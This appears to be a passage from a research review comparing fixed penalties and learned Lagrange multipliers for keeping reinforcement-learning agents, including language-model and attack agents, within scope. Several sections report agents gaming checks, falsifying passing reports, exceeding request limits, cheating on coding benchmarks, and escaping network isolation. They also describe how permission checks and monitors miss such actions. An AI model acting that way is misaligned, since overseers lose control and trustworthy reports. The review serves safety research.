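Safety Gym, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2019, rewards simulated robots for reaching goals and records a cost when they touch hazards, which are often in the way. Researchers now mostly use its 2023 successor, Safety Gymnasium. Stooke and colleagues ran experiments on Safety Gym in 2020 that compared Lagrange multiplier methods only with each other. One of these experiments is still relevant to fixed penalty weights, because the researchers deliberately made violations more rewarding.

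One experiment multiplied every reward in a navigation task by 10 and left the costs and the cost limit of 25 unchanged. A shortcut through a hazard then gained ten times as much reward, so the multiplier on costs also had to be ten times larger. A fixed weight tuned on the original task would have been a tenth of what the agent needed. The learned multiplier did rise, as the argument for constraints requires, but it hadn't reached its full value by the end of the run. It behaved as if its learning rate had been ten times lower. Rescaling the cost gradient removed this delay.

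The delay can be much longer when violations are rare. The broad scan saves 5 points and has a 1% chance of touching an off-scope host, so the agent gains from it until λ passes 500. Suppose λ starts at 66.4, where the multiplier settled in the earlier example with a budget of 0. With a learning rate of 10, an average cost of 0.01 raises λ by only 0.1 per round, so λ takes about 4,300 rounds to reach 500. At 100 episodes per round, the agent touches an off-scope host about 4,300 times before it has a reason to stop. This takes about 430,000 episodes in a simulator, and on a live network that many violations would be disastrous.

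### Nine tasks with a fixed barrier

The largest recent comparison is in *CSPO*, which trained each method on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. One method, IPO, adds a barrier to the objective that gets steeper as the average cost approaches the limit. The barrier's strength was the same on all nine tasks. The table compares IPO with a plain Lagrangian method and CSPO's own method. Each cell gives the reward and then the cost, averaged over the last 100 epochs of training, excluding the most extreme values.

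| Task | Fixed barrier (IPO) | Plain Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,124, 26.6 | 3,134, 24.3 | 3,232, 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,270, 30.4 | 6,415, 25.5 | 6,497, 18.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,826, 23.8 | 1,841, 24.6 | 2,008, 15.5 |
| Hopper | 186, 27.1 | 607, 22.6 | 1,692, 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 45, 25.6 | 64, 30.5 | 91, 4.8 |
| Car, buttons | 1.1, 34.7 | 0.5, 25.8 | 0.7, 23.4 |
| Car, goals | 27.4, 27.1 | 27.7, 26.8 | 27.1, 24.0 |
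| Point robot, buttons | 7.9, 28.6 | 9.1, 24.1 | 10.2, 24.4 |
| Point robot, goals | 23.4, 27.5 | 21.8, 22.0 | 23.8, 23.7 |

The fixed barrier exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, and the plain Lagrangian method exceeded it on four. The barrier method also earned less reward than the Lagrangian method on seven tasks, so its additional violations usually brought no gain in reward.

This is only indirect evidence against a fixed deduction. A barrier method needs a policy that already meets the limit, as *CSPO* points out, and a robot that starts out moving at random may not have one. Zhang and colleagues' penalty, which deducts a fixed amount for each unit of cost above the limit, did better on the hopper. With a factor of 20, it earned a reward of 1,255 at a cost of 24.4, about twice the reward of the plain Lagrangian method. CSPO also had a tuning advantage, since it used one setting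 for the five running and swimming tasks and another for the four navigation tasks.

### How much tuning the fixed weight gets

A comparison between a fixed weight and a multiplier depends heavily on how carefully the researchers chose the weight. *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* (2026) compares two systems for sharing radio resources between vehicles. They have the same observations, neural networks and amount of replayed data, and differ only in whether the constraint weights are fixed or adaptive. But the fixed weights came from a screening of just four settings, over 250 episodes with one random seed.

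*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searched more widely, trying eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment. Among those that did not clearly reduce the reward, it picked the one with the fewest violations. The chosen weight was 0.3 in one navigation task and 1 in another. The paper's adaptive multiplier also needed this search, which determined its upper limit and step size.

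The right penalty weight also depends on the units of the cost. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent had to explore a small world evenly while avoiding holes. The researchers needed a larger weight to get similar results when they reduced the cost of falling into a hole. A designer who lowered the severity cost of taking over a host from 10 to 2 would have to raise the weight fivefold to deter the takeover as strongly, but a budget of 0 would not need to change.

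### Results that favour penalties

A very small fixed weight is sometimes enough. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained an agent to avoid lava and save its battery, and tested weights on lava visits from 0.01 to 1. When the penalty was subtracted directly from the reward, a weight of 0.01 reduced lava visits to nearly the minimum.

The training method is a likely reason. It takes several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts each earn 1 and one of them touches lava and loses 0.01. After scaling, that attempt scores −1.73 and the others 0.58. A penalty of 1 would give exactly the same scores. But if the attempt that touched lava had also earned 0.35 more, a penalty of 0.01 would leave it with the highest reward, and it would score +1.73. Scaling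 therefore makes a tiny penalty effective only when the violation brings almost no extra reward.

The paper's preferred method scales reward and penalties separately and then combines them, which lets the designer adjust the lava rate gradually. With this method, adding a penalty for battery use made the agent visit lava more often at weights up to 0.5. Adding a penalty for noisy scans could weaken a fixed scope penalty in the same way, even if the scope penalty's weight stayed the same. A separate multiplier for scope would rise in response.

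*MC-CPO* (2026), which concerns tutoring software that may favour engagement over learning, varied its fixed penalty weight from 0.05 to 5 in its largest tasks and found that the results were not sensitive to the choice. This alone doesn't show that a fixed weight works, because the same thing would happen if every weight in the range were too small to change the agent's behaviour.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) makes the strongest claims for penalties. Besides the small grid test described earlier, it reports that its agents outperformed leading methods on several benchmarks in reward, keeping to the constraint, or both.

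However, the penalty weight in its DQN version isn't fixed. Training multiplies the weight by 0.95, down to a floor, whenever the highest total cost in recent episodes is within the limit, and never raises it. In the partner example, a starting weight of 50 would fall below the threshold of 35 after seven reductions, and the agent would then gain by using the partner's server. To prevent this, the designer would have to set the floor above 35, which requires knowing the threshold.

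*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) makes another criticism of the method. The agent loses nothing until its total cost exceeds the limit, then takes the penalty for the entire total in a single step. With a limit of 25, the 26th unit of cost triggers a deduction for all 26. This sudden drop is hard for a neural network to learn. The problem disappears when the limit is 0, but the method then becomes an ordinary fixed penalty on each violation. The method's good results at positive limits are therefore weak evidence about a scope constraint.

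### Violations during training and by the finished policy

A benchmark can report violations that occur during training and violations by the finished policy. Those during training matter if the agent trains on live systems. In a simulator they harm nobody, so the designer needs to know only what the finished policy does.

*CSPO* defines violation frequency as how often a method went over the limit in the last 70% of training, which is 350 epochs of 20,000 steps each. If its counts of violations refer to those epochs, CSPO was over the limit in 19% of them on the point robot's goal task, compared with 32% for the plain Lagrangian method and 41% for PID control. On the car's button task, the Lagrangian method was over in 61% of those epochs. On the goal task, the Lagrangian method also took longer to return below the limit, averaging 7.1 epochs, or about 140,000 steps, compared with 3.1 epochs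 for CSPO.

Some of these violations are only noise, since an agent whose true average cost is exactly 25 will have a measured average above 25 in about half of all epochs. In a live penetration test, violations can't be dismissed as noise, because each contact with an off-scope host is a real event regardless of the average.

The multiplier's settings strongly affect both stages. On Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues could remove the plain method's cost swings only by setting the learning rate so high that it reduced the reward. *CSPO* found that its plain Lagrangian method became overcautious when the multiplier started high and could violate the limit for a long time when it started low. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as widely recognised, even in methods with a single multiplier.

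Newer controllers have partly replaced PID control. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both PID and the plain multiplier as special cases of a controller that also estimates and offsets disturbances. It reports less oscillation, though only in simulation. Another approach trains only to reduce the cost whenever it exceeds a tolerance. This requires less tuning, but *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reports that some violations persist.

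Few of these figures describe a finished policy. *CSPO*'s comparison averages costs over the last 100 training epochs, when the policy was still changing, and Tessler and colleagues also report performance during training. If the cost fluctuates, the deployed version may be over the limit even when the average is under it. Someone training in a simulator can avoid this by saving many versions of the policy, testing each on fresh episodes and keeping one that passes. This favours the multiplier, because its overshoot then wastes only computing time.

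### When conditions change after training

The multiplier stops changing when training ends, so what the agent learned has to hold in conditions it has not seen. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this on agents trained with a PID-controlled multiplier. The researchers altered the trained agents' observations within fixed bounds, either at random or with an attacker that tried to raise the cost and lower the reward. The table gives the average cost over 50 episodes and 10 random seeds. The last column shows agents trained to expect the worst within those bounds.

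| Task | Normal | Random changes | Worst-case attacker | Worst-case attacker, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 7.8 | 7.2 | 75.4 | 3.8 |
| Ball, run | 4.6 | 5.2 | 241.5 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Car, run | 0.0 | 54.5 | 30.8 | 0.2 |

A low cost in normal conditions did not guarantee a low cost under the other conditions. For the ball on the run task, the attacker raised the cost more than fiftyfold while the reward fell by only 7%, from 1,132 to 1,058, so someone watching the reward would hardly have noticed. For the car on the same task, random changes alone were enough to raise the cost. Xu and colleagues did not include an agent with a fixed penalty, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is more fragile. The results do show that a constraint can hold throughout training and fail afterwards. For an attack agent, an out-of-date list of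 authorised hosts might have a similar effect.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* keeps adjusting the multiplier after deployment. This requires measuring cost reliably in the live environment, and with a budget of 0 the multiplier can rise only after a violation.

### From robots to networks

In most of these tasks, a simulated robot is allowed some cost and incurs it far more often than an attack agent is likely to leave scope. CSPO's humanoid counts as safe with an average cost of 18, which for an attack agent would mean an average of 18 off-scope actions per test. A robot can also reduce its cost gradually by slowing down or steering wider, whereas an attack agent often has no intermediate option between attacking a partner's server and leaving it alone.

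The multiplier should behave the same way for attack agents, because the update rule is the same whatever the cost counts. Attack agents will probably also need different weights for different tasks, since client networks differ in the value of their targets and the quality of their permitted routes.

The ranking of methods may not carry over to attack agents, because it comes from tasks where a cost of 24 is a success and a cost of 26 is a failure. The vehicle communications task involves a network, but its constraints concern things like conflicts over radio resources, not permission. Researchers could test this directly by training two agents on the same cost in networks with off-scope shortcuts, one with a fixed weight and one with a multiplier. They would then lengthen the training step by step and count the violations of each finished policy.

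## Language-model agents trained where violations pay

A language-model agent usually gets its scope from the prompt, so a designer might hope that clear instructions will keep it in scope and that training need only reward good work. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested this by training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on computing and reporting tasks where breaking the stated rules earned more reward than following them.

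### A permitted route and a better-paid violation

In the main task, the agent must finish a list of computing jobs before a deadline. It can run them on local hardware or send them to an external service. The prompt limits the number of external requests, but the tools keep working past the limit, and more requests mean more finished jobs and a higher reward. Switching accounts doesn't help, because the environment counts requests from all accounts together.

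Shen accepted a task only after confirming, with the tools the agent would have, that one reference solution reached the basic goal within the rules and another broke a rule to earn more than any run within the rules could. Shen's agents could therefore always reach the basic goal without breaking a rule, unlike the agents in ScopeBench. Most tasks also had a second version with a higher request limit but the same jobs and scoring. An agent that had simply learned to avoid the external service would do badly on that version.

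Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method from the earlier lava experiments that scores each attempt against others at the same task. One copy of the model trained on the task reward alone. A second copy trained on the same reward but lost 1 point if a run contained any violation, regardless of number or severity, which is a per-episode cost with a fixed penalty weight of 1. The environment kept an exact record of each run, so there were no missed violations or false alarms.

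The table shows results from 48 attempts per model at each limit, two on each of 24 tasks. A profitable violation is a run that breaks a rule and earns more than the best permitted run could.

| | Before training | Reward only | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limit, any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Tight limit, profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Tight limit, finished without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
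| Tight limit, work done (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Higher limit, work done (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on reward alone made violations that earned more reward almost six times as common, although the prompt stated the limit throughout. It also improved the model's work. Under the higher limit, which allowed the extra requests, the quality score for its work rose from 0.834 to 0.999. Someone who checked only output quality would have seen the improvement and missed the violations.

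The penalty prevented profitable violations in this test and kept most of the improvement. Under the tight limit, the penalised model did less work than the other trained model, but the other model's extra output came from unauthorised requests. The penalised model also learned to act on the limit in the prompt, making more requests when permitted. In one pair of tasks, it made 9 requests under the tight limit and 17 under the higher one, where it finished all the work.

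A result of 0 in 48 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the penalised model broke a rule in 4 attempts. Those 4 runs earned no more than the best permitted run could, but they may have earned more than this model would have managed within the rules. The results therefore don't show whether the violations were mistakes or attempts to earn more.

In a second task, called Validation, the agent repairs faulty software and publishes a report showing that the software passes its checks, but it can also alter the checks or publish an old report. After training on reward alone, all 48 attempts contained a profitable violation, compared with 1 before training. Even in the version with broader permission, the amount of real repair fell from 0.926 to 0.208. An independent check of the software would expose this agent, but not the one that exceeded its request limit,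 since that agent's output is real. Similarly, checking whether an attack agent reached its target would not expose one that got there through a partner's server.

### The size of the penalty

Let V_s be the highest reward of any run that breaks a rule, V_c the highest reward of any run that doesn't, and λ the penalty. Shen shows that the best run overall is within the rules exactly when

λ > V_s − V_c.

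This is the exact-penalty threshold for a cost of 1 per violating run. In one billing task, the best permitted run earns 0.87 and a run with unauthorised requests and an out-of-date report earns 0.91, so any penalty above 0.04 would make the permitted run score higher. Shen's reported rewards go up to about 1. If that is the top of the scale, a penalty of 1 exceeds any possible gap unless permitted work earns nothing. Shen's penalty is therefore a safe upper bound, like the one that would have kept the agent off the partner's server in the earlier example.

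The condition compares complete runs, which is enough when the agent's own choices decide whether a violation happens. For example, an agent that has used all 9 of its allowed requests will break the limit if it sends another. The condition is not enough for the broad scan from the earlier example, which touches an off-scope host only by chance. On a scale where the target is worth 1, the penalty would have to exceed 5 to prevent that scan.

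### Rare temptations and longer training

In ordinary training, only some tasks would reward a violation. Shen trained two models on the same 64 tasks, varying how often a tight limit meant that a violation raised the reward. The model that faced this conflict in 25% of its training exposure committed rewarded violations in 18.8% of tight-limit API attempts, compared with 81.3% for the model that faced it in all of its training.

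The advantage disappeared with more training. After 128 updates, a model trained with the 25% mixture committed profitable violations in 47 of 48 API attempts (97.9%). It also completed all the work in the version with the higher limit. Models trained with about 50% and 100% conflict tasks ended with violation rates of 95.8%, although after different amounts of training.

This supports the first premise of the argument for constraints, that with more training an agent finds violations that bring more reward. It doesn't test the second, that a fixed penalty eventually becomes too small, because Shen's penalty was probably above every gap from the start. A test would need penalties below some of the gaps and runs long enough for the agent to find the violations that bring the most reward.

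*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) also found that the training tasks affect how often models cheat. It tested two models that had already been through character training, one based on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values. After reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, the first model cheated on 52% of a benchmark's problems and the second on 13%. After ordinary coding training, the figures were 0.5% and 6.4%. Grounding the rules in values seems to have reduced cheating when it was rewarded, but neither model's character training was enough to prevent it.

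### Repairing an agent that has already learned to violate

The penalty worked much less well when added late than when present from the start. Shen took a model that had already learned to violate the rules and continued training it either with or without the penalty. With the penalty, 34 of 48 API attempts still contained a violation, compared with 44 without it. On Allocation, a task about spreading resources over several periods under a total limit, the figures were 31 and 43.

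One likely reason is that GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If every attempt in a group breaks a rule, each loses 1 point, and subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty. Shen reports the group size for only one run, where it was eight. If 92% of attempts contain a violation and the attempts are independent, about half of all groups of eight consist entirely of violations, and the penalty has no effect on training in those groups.

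Raising the penalty would hardly help. As in the lava example, if the attempts otherwise earn about the same, GRPO's scaling gives each attempt the same score whether the penalty is small or large. A rising Lagrange multiplier would have the same problem with this form of GRPO. A designer would do better to apply the penalty from the start, while many attempts still comply.

### Transfer to other rules and tasks

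Shen's tests on new kinds of task are especially relevant because an attack agent will meet networks and rules of engagement that its training didn't include. The table shows the share of runs with at least one violation.

| Test | Before training | Reward only | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| API requests with a new limit for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Allocation, after training only on Validation | 63% | 74% | 63% |
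| Software release, with evidence rules that change | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| The same, with permission withdrawn and later regranted | 58% | 55% | 44% |

On new Allocation tasks, the rate of profitable violations was 32.3% for the model before training, 45.2% after training on reward alone, and 27.4% after training with a penalty. The penalised model's share of runs with any violation was the same as before training. The penalty therefore seems to have prevented training from making the model worse, but there is little sign that it made the model more careful than it was originally. On an earlier set of Allocation tasks, the penalised model's rate of profitable violations was 16.7 percentage points lower than that of the model trained on reward alone (95% interval 4.2 to 31.3).

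The release tasks resemble a test in which the client changes the rules partway through. The agent prepares work, obtains a passing report and an approval, and then learns that the owner has changed the validation rule or approval terms. The work is still correct, but the report or approval no longer applies. Among models trained on Allocation and API tasks, those trained with the penalty handled this far better. When the owner also withdrew permission to use an outside vendor and later granted it again with new limits, the penalised model still broke a rule in 28 of 64 runs. All the models finished the work, so the lower violation rates didn't come from doing less.

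Shen's experiments show that a fixed penalty can teach a model to follow limits stated in its prompt, at least when the penalty exceeds the reward gap and the environment detects every violation. Shen didn't train models with a Lagrange multiplier or an action mask, so the experiments don't show whether either would have done better. None of the tasks involved breaking into a network. Each comparison uses one trained model per condition, so the interval above covers differences between tasks but not between training runs. Shen expects larger models to start out safer and perhaps to learn subtler violations, but had too little computing power to test this.

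### Penalties for unneeded authority

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, measured violations in more detail. They trained the same Qwen model to use a command line and other tools without exceeding the authority that each task needed. They scored every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area, and leaving lasting changes. Each task had a maximum for each kind, and the agent lost reward only for authority beyond that maximum, so it was not penalised for changing a file when the task required it.

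A program estimated each action's authority on six scales before the action ran, checked its actual effects afterwards, and kept the higher score on each scale. This would catch a harmless-looking command that contacts an off-scope host, provided the second check covered network traffic. If the program blocked a command, the attempt still counted against the agent. Unlike the attack agents described at the start, this agent could also ask a human for help, and it earned a small reward for doing so correctly.

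The main terms of the reward were

R = 0.60S + 0.20E − 0.20P − 0.75B + …,

where S is task success, E the quality of the evidence the agent gathered, P the excess authority, and B the severity of blocked actions. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority with P = 1 and nothing blocks it. It loses 0.20, a third of the reward for success. If no other deduction applies, exceeding its authority pays whenever this raises the chance of success by more than 33 percentage points. The weights would therefore be too low for a detour that turned likely failure into likely success. The blocking term makes up for this only when the program recognises the action.

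Tu and Tu trained the model three times and used the best version for the main test. It completed 98.48% of 2,896 test runs safely, compared with 64.36% before training. On a smaller set of tasks, the three trained versions scored 97.63%, 86.29% and 85.98%, and the untrained model scored 61.65%, so the typical gain was smaller than the 34 points in the main test.

Part of the skill was specific to the training environment. ToolPrivBench, an outside benchmark, tests whether agents choose a more powerful tool than they need, especially after a weaker one has failed temporarily. With the benchmark's normal instructions, the untrained model did so in 45.2% of cases and the trained model in 45.0%. Instructions to use as little authority as possible lowered these rates to 41.2% and 37.9%, respectively. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on the benchmark's style, reduced the trained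 model's rate to 38.05% with the normal instructions and 26.65% with the stricter ones. Designers should therefore expect to train on situations close to the real ones and also to state the scope in the prompt.

In *Trident* (2026), a language model writes code that acts as the policy in a cyber simulation. The model loses 10 points for each detected attempt to read data that the simulator is supposed to hide, the same penalty as for producing no code. This rule protects the simulation from cheating and doesn't restrict whose machines the code attacks. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent separately for safe tool use, safe tool arguments, safe responses and helpfulness. It treats safety as one of several objectives and sets no limit that the agent must meet.

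### Learned multipliers for language models

Researchers have also trained language models with Lagrange multipliers, but mostly on other problems. The most direct comparison with fixed weights is in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, whose grid experiments came up earlier. Its driving experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a route from a view of the road. The multipliers were meant to keep three kinds of violation below 1%: collisions, leaving the drivable area, and driving in the wrong direction. The table gives results for the benchmark's ordinary scenes.

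| Training | Stays in drivable area | Causes no collision | Progress along route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.836 |
| Fixed weights, chosen from the model's earlier behaviour | 76.5% | 93.2% | 0.890 |
| Any violation sets the reward to zero | 80.0% | 89.7% | 0.944 |
| Learned multipliers | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.796 |

The model seems to have made more progress by leaving the drivable area, and the fixed weights didn't deter it, although they put 80% of the weight on staying inside. The multipliers did much better, with some loss of progress, but the model still left the drivable area in 7.2% of ordinary scenes and 17% of harder artificial ones, above the 1% limit. The researchers tried only two sets of fixed weights, so a better set may exist.

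Setting the reward to zero after any violation is similar to ending an episode when the agent leaves scope. According to the paper, this removes too much information, since an attempt with one violation scores the same as an attempt with several. A designer may still want a rule this strict for a forbidden break-in, but then the agent needs enough attempts without violations to learn from.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) identifies two ways a multiplier can fail with GRPO. The first is that scaling within each group can cancel the multiplier before it affects the policy. Scaling reward and cost separately, as in the driving experiment, avoids this unless every attempt in the group breaks a rule.

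The second failure comes from biased measurement. False alarms can keep the multiplier rising, as in the earlier example with a budget of 0. If the program that scores the cost understates it by enough, the multiplier falls to zero while real violations continue. *Safety as a Budget* corrects the bias by having another language model label a few hundred training responses and fitting a correction curve to the labels. In its experiments, 4.8% of responses to unseen prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% under ordinary GRPO. Those responses were text rather than tool calls, but false alarms from ScopeBench's judge would bias a multiplier in the same way.

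*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) is the closest of these to the combination of mask and cost suggested earlier for attack agents. Its language-model agents treat simulated patients. A mask restricts each choice to the actions the environment allows at that point, and separate multipliers act on a safety cost and on the cost of diagnostic tests. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a multiplier in the same way for models that control robots. Neither paper applies a multiplier to actions that an owner has forbidden, so its effect on unauthorised tool calls is still an open question.

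### Frontier agents and checks at the tool call

Much more capable agents have left their scope on real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber evaluation. According to Shen, they were looking for solutions to their tasks and exploited weaknesses in the infrastructure to get past their network isolation. This looks like the reward-seeking in Shen's experiments, but showing that reward training caused it would require a comparison with the same model before that training.

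*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training is the wrong place to enforce permission because a model doesn't hold the record of what its user has authorised. It proposes that a separate program with that record check every tool call. Shen's results weaken this argument where the prompt states the authorisation, because the penalised model learned to use it. But they also support an outside check, since that model still broke the rules in 8.3% of runs on familiar tasks and in 44% of runs when permission changed in an unfamiliar task.

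*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes training agents inside an enforced boundary so that they learn to find good solutions within it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends checking access before each tool call and requiring new authorisation for any action outside the scope.

Checks of this kind also miss violations. Tu and Tu report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, so the company introduced an automatic mode in which other models decide. In Anthropic's own test on 52 actions that went too far, those models let 17% through. In an outside test, the miss rate was up to 81%, and 36.8% of actions never reached the check.

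Training and checking can still reinforce each other. As a rough illustration, suppose each run that violates the scope does so once, and the check misses 17% of violations at random. A violation would then get through in about 13% of runs for an agent that violates the scope in 75% of them, and in about 1.4% for an agent that does so in 8.3%. The misses won't stay random if the agent trains with the check in place and earns reward for whatever passes, because training will then favour the violations that the check misses.
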